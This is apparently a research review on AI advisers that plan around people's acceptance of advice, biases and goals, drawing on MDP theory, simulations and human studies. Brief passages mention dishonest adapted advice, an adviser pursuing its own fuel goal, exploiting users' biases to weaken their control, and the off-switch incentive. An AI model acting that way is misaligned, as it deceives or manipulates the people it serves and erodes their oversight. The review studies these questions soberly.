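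The second term in each formula is the same whatever the assistant advises, so the best advice in a state is the action that would be best if she took it now and then accepted later advice only with probability α. The task-optimal action, which is best for someone who follows all advice, can be bad advice because it is chosen as if she will accept all later advice.

An assistant that plans in this way can always recommend what she would do anyway, so its best advice never leaves her worse off than her baseline. But Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that for any α between 0 and 1, however close to 1, there is an MDP in which task-optimal advice leaves her arbitrarily far below her baseline.

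The proof uses a case analogous to a doctor with a new treatment. The treatment brings a one-off gain of 0.1 if the doctor follows it up correctly. The doctor's usual policy never uses the treatment but would follow it up incorrectly, causing harm in every later period. With future rewards discounted by a factor of 0.99 per period, the usual policy earns about 98. A doctor who accepts 90% of the task-optimal advice earns only about 80, although the treatment could add no more than 0.1. The loss grows without limit as the discount factor approaches 1.

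In some cases, α doesn't affect what the assistant should say. Task-optimal advice is best if the person follows everything, and there is always some threshold below 1 above which it remains best. If she follows nothing, no advice has any effect. Task-optimal advice is also best when actions don't affect later situations, as when a doctor sees a series of unrelated patients, because ignoring one recommendation doesn't make the next one worse. If her own policy already achieves the best possible result, the assistant can recommend that policy.

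### How much is lost

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet calculated the loss in two small problems. In one, an operator decides in each period whether to repair a deteriorating machine or wait. In the other, a doctor chooses a low, medium or high dose for a patient whose illness has five levels of severity. The doctor aims to keep the patient alive with as little invasive treatment as possible. Each loss below is the gap between task-optimal advice and the best advice for the same α, at the value of α where that gap is widest.

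| Problem | Person's own policy | Largest loss | Where task-optimal advice does well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Always wait | 13.34% | Optimal for α ≥ 0.88 |
| Machine | Repair only after a breakdown | 4.01% | Within 0.5% for α ≥ 0.35 |
| Dose | Always low | 6.52% | Optimal for α ≥ 0.82 |
| Dose | Always medium | 0.97% | Optimal for α ≥ 0.51 |
| Dose | Always high | About 0% | Optimal for α ≥ 0.20 |

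The person's own policy matters here as much as α. A doctor who always prescribes a high dose errs on the side of safety, so ignoring the advice does little harm, but one who always prescribes a low dose under-treats the sickest patients whenever the advice isn't followed. An acceptance rate is therefore of limited use to an assistant that doesn't know what the person does when they don't follow its advice.

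### Estimating acceptance

An assistant that meets a new person knows neither α nor the baseline. Dieckow and Murena's assistant starts with a range of candidates for both and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. After advising a′ in state s it sees the person take action a, which has probability

α · 1[a = a′] + (1 − α) π_θ(a | s)

under each candidate, where 1[a = a′] equals one if she did as advised and zero if not, and θ holds the parameters of her own policy. The assistant then draws a sample of candidates, works out the best advice for each, and chooses its suggestion from the average of the results.

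If she follows advice to do something she would rarely do unprompted, the estimate of α rises. The assistant learns nothing about α when she follows advice to do what she always does, and cautious advice is often of this kind. An assistant that recommends the old road because it believes α is low may never find out that α is high, unless it occasionally suggests something bolder.

Dieckow and Murena tested the approach on simulated people who had to reach a target on a grid, with a reward of 1 for arriving and a penalty of 0.01 per step. Landmarks attracted or repelled these people, which distorted their routes. When the assistant knew α and the distortions, adapted advice led to a higher average reward than task-optimal advice across 20 random sets of landmark preferences, and the reward varied less. The advantage was largest when α was low.

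On a grid with strongly repellent zones, the assistant that had to infer both did as well as one that was given them, and clearly better than task-optimal advice for α up to 0.3. When the person moved at random, it did about as well as task-optimal advice. In the last experiment, where acceptance decayed exponentially and the assistant could stay silent, it saved its suggestions for the states where they mattered most.

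No people took part in these tests. The scores depend only on the target and the steps, so a dislike of some landmark counts as a mistake. But a real person might have good reason to avoid the landmark. Her dislike would then belong in ω, and the "better" route would be worse for her than its score suggests.

Performance suffered most when the assistant greatly overestimated α, and the commuter's case helps to explain why. If α is really 0.25 and the assistant believes it is 0.8, it recommends the new road and leaves her with 0.4375. If α is really 0.8 and the assistant believes it is 0.25, it recommends the old road and leaves her with 0.5, when she could have had 0.74. Underestimating α loses more in this example, but only overestimating it leaves her worse off than she would be alone. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove more generally that if the assistant knows only that α lies in some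 range, the advice with the best guaranteed return is the advice that would be optimal for the lowest value in the range. The assistant therefore needs only a safe lower bound on α, which is easier to get than an exact estimate.

### Experiments with people

The calculations so far give every piece of advice the same chance of acceptance, but people accept some suggestions more readily than others. Write α(a) for the chance that the commuter accepts advice to take action a, and b for what she would do otherwise. Compared with silence, the advice is then worth

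α(a) × [Q(a) − Q(b)]

A slightly worse action can be better advice by this measure if she is much more likely to accept it, even for a single decision.

In *When Suboptimal Rules*, Elmalech, Sarne and colleagues (2015) started from nearly the same formula and tested the idea on 300 people recruited online, split evenly between two games with counter-intuitive answers. In one game, a buyer makes a single offer for a company. Its value to the owner is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The owner knows this value and sells if the offer is higher. The company is worth x times as much to the buyer. If the owner sells, the value to the owner must be below the offer, and on average it is half the offer, so the buyer's expected profit from a sale is (x/2 − 1) times the offer. The buyer should therefore offer 0 if x is below 2 and 100 if x is above 2. Without advice, only 3% of people did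 so.

A third of the players had no adviser, a third saw the optimal offer, and a third saw an offer that the researchers had shifted towards what people find natural. When x was 1.6, for example, the shifted advice was to offer about 11 instead of 0. When x was above 2, almost 43% of offers with optimal advice came within 10 of the optimum, compared with 64% with shifted advice. When x was below 2, the figures were 35% and 40%.

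In the other game, people estimated the probability that two students in a class share a birthday. Depending on class size, 28% to 38% of those shown the correct answer still gave an estimate more than 20 percentage points away from it. Among those shown a figure that was somewhat too low, only 16% to 32% were that far from the correct answer.

Optimal advice still did better than no advice in both games, so it did not cause outright harm as in the commuter's example. This is to be expected, since the rounds were independent and rejecting a suggestion could not leave anyone stranded. The shifted advice must have worked through the way people responded to it. At x = 3, where both advisers recommended 100, people who had been playing with the shifted adviser came closer to the optimum, and Elmalech and colleagues suggest that they had come to trust it more. The differences between the three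 groups were statistically significant, but the reported test compares all three at once, so it does not show whether the two advisers' groups differed significantly from each other.

If trust builds up in this way, an assistant should consider how its advice will affect later acceptance. Levy and Sarne (2016), in *Intelligent Advice Provisioning for Repeated Interaction*, recruited hundreds of people to test two methods of giving repeated advice, one meant to raise profit and the other to raise satisfaction with the adviser. Each improved the measure it targeted, and on the other measure it did at least as well as no advice, optimal advice or shifted advice designed for a single interaction.

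*Strategic Advice Provision in Repeated Human-Agent Interactions*, by Azaria, Gal and colleagues, studies a problem much closer to the commuter's. Each day, 123 online participants chose among four roads with varying travel times and fuel use, aiming for short journeys. Those who were always advised to take the fastest road accepted the advice 63.6% of the time, and their journeys averaged 56.6 minutes, compared with 64 minutes for people without advice. They still rejected the fastest road on more than a third of days, partly out of reasonable caution, because the researchers had told everyone that the adviser's goal differed from theirs. When the adviser always recommended the road that used the least fuel, acceptance fell to 31.0%.

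The researchers' own adviser weighed time against fuel, using a model in which drivers give recent journeys more weight than older ones. It cut fuel use from 6.20 litres to 5.08, but the drivers' journeys took 64.8 minutes, no shorter than without advice. Predicting which advice drivers will accept evidently helps an adviser to pursue its own goal as well as the driver's.

In a second task, 272 participants chose among ten climate-control settings in a simulated car. Those whose advice was the best setting for them chose exactly that setting only 36.7% of the time. In this task, people could also choose a setting close to the advised one, and those who got this advice scored slightly higher on average than people without advice.

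### Overridden recommendations at work

Professionals override software too, even when they share its goal. In a pilot at the fashion chain Zara, a system that recommended clearance prices raised revenue by 5.8%. Zara then introduced the system and expected managers to follow it voluntarily, because its incentive scheme rewarded them in proportion to revenue. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) examined the 2010 winter sales in 56 countries. Managers accepted 61.0% of the recommended prices in countries where Zara owned the stores, and 46.4% in franchise countries.

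Before the system arrived, managers cut prices when stock looked unlikely to sell out in time, and merged price categories so that they had fewer prices to set. They still leaned towards these rules when they rejected its recommendations. In stores that Zara owned, the chance of rejection was 0.9 percentage points higher for each additional week that a category would take to sell out, and 2.6 points higher for each additional price category. The median recommendation was to leave the price alone, while the median manager's decision was a cut of about 20%. These are correlations, but they fit the idea that people return to an established baseline when they ignore advice. They fit a single fixed α less well, because acceptance varied with the situation. Franchise managers, though, were if anything slightly more willing to accept recommendations when they had more prices to set.

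Some overrides are improvements. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) let merchants at a car-parts retailer override a data-driven tool. The merchants overrode 71.24% of its recommendations, which reduced overall profitability by 5.77%, according to the published figures cited by Grand-Clément and Pauphilet. On products whose sales were still growing, however, the merchants did better than the tool, perhaps because it had little sales history to learn from. In Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's own model, a person who follows part of some suboptimal advice can do better than either the advice or her baseline would alone.

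Sun and colleagues studied Alibaba's warehouses, where an algorithm recommended a box for each order. Workers sometimes used a smaller box, because the algorithm didn't account for items that fold or compress, and may sometimes have used a larger one to save effort. Sun and colleagues changed the recommendations for orders where workers were likely to override them. Rejections fell by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%, so adapting the advice helped in a real workplace as well as in online games.

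### Raising acceptance instead

If an assistant always gives task-optimal advice, persuading people to take it, for instance by explaining its reasons, can lower their reward when the persuasion only partly succeeds. Raising the commuter's acceptance α from 0.05 to 0.25 would lower her expected reward from 0.48 to 0.44, and she would gain from having the assistant only once α passed 0.5. Theory gives persuasion some support, because Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that the best return an assistant can achieve never falls as α rises. But their proof assumes that the assistant knows the task correctly and adjusts its advice to each new α.

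Explanations vary in how well they persuade. When Zara first showed managers the revenue measure that its system was maximising, acceptance in franchise countries did not change detectably relative to countries where Zara owned the stores. A year later it added the manager's own figure from the previous year for comparison, and franchise acceptance rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to the countries with Zara-owned stores. The increase was largest, at about 15 points, among managers who had accepted least before the change. Zara made each change everywhere at once, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial would give. Elmalech and colleagues report that earlier attempts to convince people of the optimal offer in the company game had little success. People also differ in how they respond to explanations. *Decoding AI's Nudge* (Li, Lu and Yin, 2024) found that explanations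 appeared to redirect the attention of intuitive decision makers more than that of reflective ones.

A higher acceptance rate is a poor target when some of the advice is wrong, and people do accept bad advice, including from chatbots. A good explanation can make them more selective. *Subgoal-Based Explanations for Unreliable Intelligent Decision Support Systems* (2022) reports that people who learned which intermediate goal a suggestion served avoided more of the bad suggestions than people who saw only the recommended action. Many people are selective without such help. In *AI-Assisted Decision-making* (2022), Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues asked people to classify noisy images with the help of AI systems of varying accuracy. They modelled acceptance as depending on the person's confidence and the system's, and concluded that participants used the advice quite effectively.

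Teaching is more promising than persuasion because it improves what the person does when she ignores the advice. If the commuter learned to turn right at the junction, task-optimal advice would earn her an expected 0.5 + α/2, which beats the old road at any α above zero. At α = 0.25 she would expect 0.625. Persuasion alone would have to raise α to about 0.7 to match that.

People can learn such strategies. In *Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids* (2022), step-by-step instructions raised an average score for far-sighted planning from 35.1% to 63.8% in a road-trip task and from 50.8% to 83.3% in a mortgage task. In *Improving Human Sequential Decision-Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri found that even a single simple tip can improve play in a game. Players followed some tips more than others, and they combined the tips with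 their own experience to discover further strategies.

Unlike adapted advice, teaching takes the person's time and effort. But adapted advice can be dishonest. The birthday adviser gave people a probability that its designers knew was too low. Recommending the old road to the commuter, however, is honest, because that road is the better choice for someone who would probably ignore the next instruction.

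## How can an assistant learn the goal and the other factors together?

An assistant can plan around someone's habits and limits more easily if it knows what she is trying to achieve. Dieckow and Murena's assistant, for instance, had to work out how landmarks distorted people's routes, but it knew which square they were trying to reach. When the goal is unknown too, any refusal could mean that the person doesn't want what the assistant suggested, or that she wants it but turns it down because of effort, habit or a false belief.

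De Peuter and Kaski deal with both unknowns at once in their work on zero-shot assistance, published in the proceedings of the AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence in June 2023. "Zero-shot" means that the assistant has no earlier record to learn from. Their example is an architect who knows how to design a house but has never designed this one for these clients, so the assistant can learn about her only while she works.

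### What the assistant knows

The assistant knows the task's states, actions and transition probabilities, and how heavily to discount later rewards. It knows the form of the reward function but not the parameters ω. If the task is to plan a day trip, the assistant may know that the person weighs enjoyment against ticket prices, but not which subjects she enjoys or how much she will pay. De Peuter and Kaski do not think this assumes much, since the set of candidate reward functions could in principle contain every possible one, but they concede that a suitable set may be hard to specify.

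The assistant also has the user model π̂(a | s, a′; θ, ω), again without the parameter values, and starts with prior probabilities for ω and θ. The model keeps the person's way of responding fixed, so it cannot represent someone who tires during the task or gradually comes to trust the assistant.

The assistant then faces an MDP of its own, in which the actions are pieces of advice and the reward is the person's reward. If it advises a′ in state s, the probability that the task moves to state s′ is

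P(s′ | s, a′; θ, ω) = Σ_a π̂(a | s, a′; θ, ω) P(s′ | s, a)

The assistant's advice affects the task only through what the person decides to do. Each pair (ω, θ) defines a different MDP, the problem of helping one particular kind of person, and the assistant doesn't know which one it is facing.

### How the person responds to advice

The user model divides the person's response into two choices. She first picks the best action that she can think of, following the choice rule with precision β₁ and with utility Q̂(a), the Q-value as she sees it. Write p₁(a) for the probability that she picks action a. She then compares her choice a with the advised action a′, and switches with probability

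p(a → a′) = exp(β₂ [Q̂(a′) − Q̂(a)]) / (1 + exp(β₂ [Q̂(a′) − Q̂(a)]))

The precision β₂ is separate from β₁ because it is easier to compare two actions than to find a good one among many. Together, the two choices give the probability that she ends up taking the advised action:

π̂(a′ | s, a′; θ, ω) = p₁(a′) + Σ_{a≠a′} p₁(a) p(a → a′)

The first term covers the case where she would have chosen a′ anyway. Any other action a has probability p₁(a) [1 − p(a → a′)]. In design tasks she can also leave the design unchanged, which the model treats as another possible switch.

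The acceptance probability therefore now depends on how the advice compares with her own idea, instead of being a fixed α. With β₂ = 2, she switches 80% of the time if the advised action is worth 0.69 more than her own, and 20% of the time if it is worth 0.69 less. This fits the managers at Zara better than a single α does, because their acceptance varied with the situation.

The model leaves out trust, however. The person gives no weight to the fact that an adviser recommended the action, so a run of good suggestions does not make her more receptive to the next one. In Elmalech and colleagues' company game, it seemed to. The person in the model also judges advice by her own beliefs, even when they are wrong, so a baker who overestimates the demand for croissants will welcome a suggestion to bake too many.

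### Learning from a refusal

After each response, the assistant updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. If b_t(ω, θ) is the probability that it gave to a pair before the response, then

b_{t+1}(ω, θ) ∝ π̂(a_t | s_t, a′_t; θ, ω) b_t(ω, θ)

where the sign ∝ means that the assistant rescales the results to sum to one. Pairs under which the response was likely gain probability, and the others lose it. A single action can thus change what the assistant believes about the goal and about the other factors.

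Suppose someone is planning a day in a city. She may or may not like art, and she may or may not refuse stops that are far from her route. The assistant starts by considering the four combinations equally likely. It suggests a distant museum, which she refuses, and then a nearby one, which she accepts. The table shows the chance that someone with each combination would accept each museum, and the assistant's rounded beliefs after each response.

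| Type | Accepts distant museum | Accepts nearby museum | Belief after the refusal | Belief after the acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes art, goes anywhere | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Doesn't like art, goes anywhere | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Likes art, refuses distant stops | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Doesn't like art, refuses distant stops | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.15 |

A goal-only assistant assumes that the user will travel any distance. When she refuses the distant museum, it lowers the probability that she likes art from 0.50 to 0.20. The factor-aware assistant lowers it only to 0.40, because it expects an art lover who avoids distant stops to refuse too. It also raises the probability that she avoids distant stops from 0.50 to 0.66.

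When she accepts the nearby museum, the goal-only assistant goes back to 0.50, as if the two answers had cancelled out, while the factor-aware assistant moves to 0.72. Their next suggestions will differ because the goal-only assistant gives any further museum a 50% chance of acceptance, near or far, whereas the factor-aware one gives a nearby museum 63% and a distant museum 16%.

The factor-aware assistant does well here because its list of types is complete. If she had refused the distant museum because she went there last year, the assistant would still have attributed the refusal to taste or distance. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) also proves, for a simple model of repeated choices, that watching a person's actions can never reveal a bias that distorts outcomes in the same way whatever the person believes. Intervening can expose a tendency to discount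 evidence against one's beliefs, but it is not known whether watching alone could.

### Choosing what to suggest

A suggestion can be useful because the person accepts it or because her answer is informative, and these benefits can conflict. At the start of the example, the assistant expects the nearby museum to succeed 50% of the time and the distant one 27.5% of the time. Yet her answer about the distant museum gives 0.34 bits of information about which of the four types she is, compared with 0.28 bits for the nearby one. One bit is the information in the toss of a fair coin.

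To weigh the two aims exactly, a planner would have to consider every suggestion, every response to it, the revised beliefs after each response, and then every further suggestion. This soon becomes unmanageable. De Peuter and Kaski adapt a method that avoids revising beliefs during the search, which Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012) introduced in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*. The assistant simulates many possible futures, each in the following way:

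1. It draws one pair (ω, θ) from its current beliefs. This fixes an imaginary person for the whole simulation.
2. It picks the advice a′ with the highest value of Q(h, a′) + c √(ln N(h) / N(h, a′)).
3. It draws the imaginary person's response from the user model and moves to the resulting state.
4. It scores the result with that person's own reward function, then returns to step 2 until it reaches new ground or a limit on depth.
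5. It adds the total reward to the running average Q for each piece of advice that it tried.

Here h is the sequence of advice and states since the start of the simulation, N(h) is the number of simulations that have reached h, and N(h, a′) is the number that then tried a′. The square-root term favours advice that has been tried few times, and c sets how strongly. After the simulations, the assistant gives the advice with the highest average.

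The assistant does not need to recalculate its beliefs during the simulations. Suppose that 1,000 simulations begin with the distant museum, 250 for each type of person. About 725 of the simulated people refuse it, and about 288 of those like art. That is 40%, the same figure that Bayes' rule gave. The simulations that continue after the refusal therefore contain the right mixture of people, and the assistant finds the best next suggestion for that mixture. The value of the first suggestion then includes the benefit of knowing more when making the second. *Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014) explains that K simulations that look T steps ahead need on the order of K samples and one belief update, instead of TK samples and many updates.

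The original method assumed that the reward function was known and only the transition probabilities were uncertain. De Peuter and Kaski changed step 4, where the assistant has to use the sampled ω because one imaginary person may enjoy a trip that bores another.

Guez and colleagues prove that their planner converges to the best possible policy as the number of simulations grows without limit. For the day trip described below, De Peuter and Kaski ran 750,000 simulations per decision and looked only two suggestions ahead, so information had value only if it improved the next suggestion. One simulated trip still took about ten hours of processor time.

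Their experiments do not show how much the assistant gains by anticipating what it will learn. Zhu and colleagues, whose assistant proposes changes to a design, isolated this gain in a small simulation. The person prefers one of two goals, but the assistant does not know which, and it can make two proposals. Her preferred goal is worth 5 to her and the other is worth 4, so proposing either one immediately yields at least 4. A halfway step is worth 1 if it leads to the preferred goal and −3 if it leads to the other, so her reaction to it is evidence of which goal she prefers.

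A planner that anticipated the change in its beliefs always began with a halfway step and reached the preferred goal in 81.5% of 200 episodes. Another planner looked equally far ahead but kept its beliefs fixed during the search. It never began with a halfway step and reached the preferred goal in 55.5% of episodes. The person's outcome was only slightly better with the first planner, because the wrong goal was almost as good. The average final value was 4.73 with the first planner and 4.54 with the second.

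Zhu and colleagues also prove that, in their model, the most informative proposal for learning how hard someone finds it to evaluate large changes is one that she will probably refuse. In their illustration, the chance that she accepts it is only about 17%, so an assistant that maximises its acceptance rate would never make that proposal.

### The simulated day trip

De Peuter and Kaski ran their experiments only on simulated people. They simulated each person with the two-stage user model and drew the person's ω and θ from essentially the same distributions that the assistant used as its prior beliefs. The assistant was therefore looking for exactly the kind of biases that the simulated people had.

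In the first experiment, the person plans a day out from 100 places of interest. Each place has a location, a visiting time and an admission price, and covers some of 20 topics. Her parameters ω specify which topics she likes and how much she is willing to spend. She adds or removes one place at a time, and software orders the stops to minimise walking. Once the plan exceeds twelve hours, she can only remove places. About half of the simulated people had an anchoring bias and would not consider adding any place more than 500 metres from their current route.

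De Peuter and Kaski compared advice with several forms of automation. One watched the person plan alone for a while, inferred her parameters, and then took over. Another asked her which of two trips she preferred before taking over. A third made the decisions itself but could hand control back to her for a step when it was unsure. Advice did better than the two that watched her act, but both of those inferred θ as well as ω. The result therefore shows that advice has an advantage over automation, but not that an assistant does better by accounting for the factors than by considering only the goal.

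The measure was the value of the trip after a given number of interactions, which were actions the person took or questions she answered. Over 75 runs, people with advice had significantly better trips than people with any of the automated methods from 18 interactions onward. Advice was slow to pull ahead because each trip began empty and only the person could add to it. A hybrid assistant, which could also change the trip directly, was ahead from 8 interactions onward.

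In 50 further runs, nobody had the anchoring bias and the assistant knew this. Advice then took the lead after 9 interactions. The bias delayed the benefit even though the assistant had a model of it, because the model didn't make people consider distant places. The hybrid could avoid this problem by adding stops itself, which also lengthened the route and so brought more places within 500 metres of it.

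The assistant inferred θ with 95% accuracy after two interactions, and its acceptance rate rose sharply over the first five. The rate fell after ten interactions, although the estimate of the reward function had not worsened. De Peuter and Kaski think few worthwhile additions were left by then, and random suggestions also became less acceptable around then. A run of refusals late in a task may therefore mean the plan is nearly finished.

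### The simulated bakery

In the second experiment, a person runs a business, such as a bakery, that sells three products over 50 periods. In each period she decides how much to make before she knows the demand. Unsold goods cost money to store, and unmet demand drives customers away. Stock carries over, so she can't undo a bad decision as she could in the day trip. Her ω contains the profits and costs. Her θ is a single number for how optimistic or pessimistic she is. If demand has mean μ and standard deviation σ, she plans as though it will be exactly μ + θσ.

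| Method | Mean total discounted reward (± standard error), 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 123.7 ± 11.7 |
| Automation that can hand back control | 163.1 ± 8.7 |
| Inference, then automation | 165.6 ± 9.0 |
| Advice plus automation | 175.0 ± 8.3 |
| Advice | 185.5 ± 8.5 |
| Automation with the true reward function | 187.6 ± 7.6 |

Advice closed 97% of the gap between the unassisted person and an automated system that knew her goal from the start, but she had to make all 50 decisions herself. For someone who wanted to make very few decisions, the best method was to automate immediately from the prior beliefs, without observing her. The hybrid assistant did best from 19 decisions onward, until pure advice overtook it at 50. De Peuter and Kaski conclude in general that advice with automation outperforms advice alone. Here, that holds for reward relative to the person's effort, but not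 for total reward.

### The value of inferring the bias

The central claim of zero-shot assistance is that inferring θ improves the advice. De Peuter and Kaski tested this in the bakery by replacing the inference with a fixed assumption about bias. The mean reward was 185.5 when the assistant inferred the bias, compared with 179.9 when it assumed that everyone was optimistic, 175.5 when it assumed that nobody was biased and 173.3 when it assumed that everyone was pessimistic. They describe the advantage as small but statistically significant.

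Most of the improvement in this task came from having an adviser that planned well and learned the goal. Advice that ignored the person's bias raised the reward by 51.8 points over the unassisted person. Inferring the bias added another 10.0 points, about a sixth of the total gain.

In the day trip, one version of the assistant assumed that nobody had the anchoring bias and another assumed that everybody did. Both fell significantly behind the full version after 11 interactions. Before that, the bias hardly mattered because attractive places close to the route were the best suggestions for everyone. An assistant that makes only a few suggestions may therefore gain little from inferring such a factor.

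The ablations support the claim under favourable conditions, since they show what an assistant gains by finding the right value of a bias whose form it already knows. De Peuter and Kaski did not test a user model of the wrong form, and they doubt that anyone could build a perfect one for humans. If a factor missing from θ affects the user's decisions, the assistant could attribute its effects to ω or to a factor that θ does include. The experiments don't measure how much harm that would do.

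### Advice compared with automation

Advice led to slightly better estimates of the reward function than automation did, but De Peuter and Kaski consider the difference too small to explain the results. They attribute the results more to the person's ability to refuse suggestions. The person usually ignores a bad suggestion, which leaves the trip unchanged, whereas a bad change by an automated system takes effect. They also consider advice safer for this reason.

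The museum example shows when this reasoning holds. Let q be the probability that the person would like a museum, and suppose that visiting it is worth 1 to her if she would and −1 if she wouldn't. Write α₊ for the chance that she accepts a museum she would like, and α₋ for the chance that she accepts one she wouldn't. Adding the museum without asking is worth q − (1 − q) on average, and suggesting it is worth α₊ q − α₋ (1 − q). Suggesting is better if

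(1 − q)(1 − α₋) > q (1 − α₊)

The left side is the harm she avoids by refusing bad suggestions, and the right side is the benefit she misses by refusing good ones. With q at 0.72, α₊ at 0.8 and α₋ at 0.2, suggesting a nearby museum is worth 0.52 and adding it without asking is worth 0.45. If she accepted bad suggestions as readily as good ones, suggesting the museum would be worth only 0.36. Suggesting loses its advantage if she accepts more than about 47% of bad suggestions, or if the assistant is more than 80% sure that she would like the museum, leaving aside any value she places on making her own decisions.

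*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) reaches a similar result for a robot that can either act or let a human decide whether it should. The robot has an incentive to leave the decision to the human if the human is somewhat rational and the robot is uncertain what the human wants. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) adds that the incentive weakens if the robot is very certain what the human wants and knows the human is irrational. Both conditions depend on the robot's estimates, so an overconfident assistant would stop asking too soon.

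De Peuter and Kaski's user model made their simulated people refuse bad advice, but real people often accept it. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people, who answered questions about small visual details in films and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose the questions and the AI model so that the AI's answers would nearly always be wrong. In one experiment, when money was at stake, participants without AI got 27% of the answers right and declined to answer 41% of the questions. Those who could ask the AI got 16% right and declined only 8%. In another experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as an assistant's suggestion might, and people again seldom declined to answer.

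Refusing advice can also take effort, which the two-stage user model leaves out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work, or when they viewed AI more favourably.

Other people are too sceptical. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the United States Military Academy with the general public. The 1,592 members of the public followed incorrect advice in 9% of trials, and both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept incorrect advice. By rejecting advice they avoided some mistakes but also missed good advice, which is the loss on the right side of the inequality.

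How well refusals protect someone probably depends on what is wrong with the advice. Most people know whether they like museums, so a person should be good at catching suggestions that rest on a wrong estimate of ω. De Peuter and Kaski's assistant, which knows the task itself, makes mainly this kind of mistake. She will be worse at catching an error about a fact she doesn't know, such as the colour of a football shirt in a film, or one that agrees with a false belief of her own.

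De Peuter and Kaski acknowledge that some biases lead people to follow bad advice, but say the assistant can allow for this by being more careful, if its user model includes those biases. If someone will accept any suggestion, suggesting an action has the same effect as taking it, so the assistant needs to be as sure of that person's goal as if it were taking the action itself. De Peuter and Kaski also warn that an assistant with an accurate user model could exploit a person's biases to weaken their control.

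### Later work

Later studies have applied the approach to other tasks and other factors, still with simulated people. In *Cooperative Bayesian Optimization for Imperfect Agents* (Khoshvishkaie, Mikkola and colleagues, 2024), the assistant and the person search together for the highest point of an unknown function. The assistant chooses one coordinate, then the person chooses the other. They share a known aim, so there is no hidden ω, but the assistant must infer how reluctant the person is to revise her beliefs and how much she likes to explore. It then picks coordinates for which she is likely to choose a good second coordinate. This planning helped the pair find the highest point as long as the person did not explore too much. In case the user model is poor, Khoshvishkaie and colleagues also give the assistant some credit for choosing coordinates that look promising based on its own knowledge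 of the function.

Zhu and colleagues return to the case where the goal is hidden and add the effort of evaluating a proposal, which the zero-shot model assumes is zero. In their main simulation, the person wants to reach the end of one of four branches, and the assistant doesn't know which. It can propose a distant point, which would save time but is hard for her to evaluate, or a closer one. When evaluation took a lot of effort, their planner brought 51.5% of people to the right place within five proposals. The figure was 21.5% for a planner that inferred the same parameters but considered only the next proposal, and 99% for one that knew the parameters from the start. When evaluation took less effort, their planner did no better than those that considered only the next proposal. Planning further ahead therefore helped only when the effort was a serious obstacle, much as inferring the anchoring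 bias helped only after the attractive nearby places had run out.

*More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) considers a different obstacle, forgetting. It simulates people who must remember an object to choose the right exit from a maze. The assistant knows the goal but not how quickly each person forgets. It learns to leave people with good memories alone, remind moderately forgetful people of what they saw, and tell the most forgetful people which way to go, because they would forget a reminder before they could use it.

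## How can planning depth and memory be inferred from actions?

An assistant can adapt to someone who forgets quickly or plans only a few steps ahead, but it must first infer these limits from her actions. The choice rule is of limited use for this because it makes serious errors rarer than minor ones but ignores how hard the better option was to find.

*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) illustrates the problem with a maze that can contain two prizes, a blue star and an orange star. A person walks to the blue star when it is the only one there. When both are there, she goes to the orange one, so she evidently prefers it. But in a maze where the route to the orange star takes more searching to find, she settles for the blue one, even though the best route to the orange star is no longer than before.

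With equal defaults, the choice rule gives the orange star the same probability, q, in both mazes, because the rewards and the routes are worth the same. The chance that she picks orange in the easy maze and blue in the hard one is q(1 − q), which is at most 0.25. Suppose instead that she prefers orange, can search only a limited number of steps ahead, and slips 10% of the time. The chance of the same two choices is then 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Ten such pairs are more than 100,000 times as likely under the limited search as under the choice rule with equal defaults.

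Some versions of the choice rule let β vary from state to state, but this doesn't solve the problem, because even at β = 0 the person picks each star half the time. A low β can explain why she picks orange less often, but not why she picks blue more often than orange. A goal-only assistant that saw her only in the hard maze would conclude that she likes blue and lead her to it. An assistant that knew how far ahead she can search could give her a hint at the start, such as "move right", and leave the rest to her.

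### Latent inference budgets

Jacob and colleagues replace the random error with a search that stops too early. In their model, the person runs an anytime algorithm, meaning a procedure that can stop after any step and still give an answer. Her budget, n, is the number of steps she runs. It is "latent" because an observer sees her actions but not her search. She draws a new budget for each decision from a distribution p(n | η), where η describes how far she usually searches. The probability of an action is then

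P(a | s) = Σ_n p(n | η) π(a | s; ω, n)

Here π(a | s; ω, n) is the probability that she takes action a if her search stops after n steps. The fitting procedure looks for the values of ω and η that together make the observed actions most probable.

Recording the action probabilities after each step of a single 20-step search gives the predictions for every budget from 1 to 20 steps. This works because the search passes through the stopping point of each shorter search. Running the searches separately would take 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 steps.

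In the star example, suppose a search finds the blue star after two steps in either maze, and the orange star after three steps in the easy maze and six in the hard one. If the person prefers orange, her choice of orange in the easy maze means her budget was at least three steps, and her choice of blue in the hard maze means it was at most five. Barring slips, an assistant can infer both her preference and her budget from the two choices together, but not from either one alone.

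### A maze, a naming game and chess

Jacob and colleagues first tested the model on synthetic data. Simulated people with budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps walked through mazes with five exits, and the model had to infer both the budgets and the reward at each exit. In new positions, it predicted 44% of actions correctly, compared with 20% for the random-error model and 5% and 16% for models that assumed fixed budgets of 0 and 20 steps. Guessing among the four directions would be right about 25% of the time, so these three models had presumably learned misleading rewards.

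The model recovered the budgets almost perfectly, and Jacob and colleagues attribute its remaining errors to its reward estimates. The rewards were therefore harder to learn than the budgets, even though the simulated people searched exactly as the model assumed.

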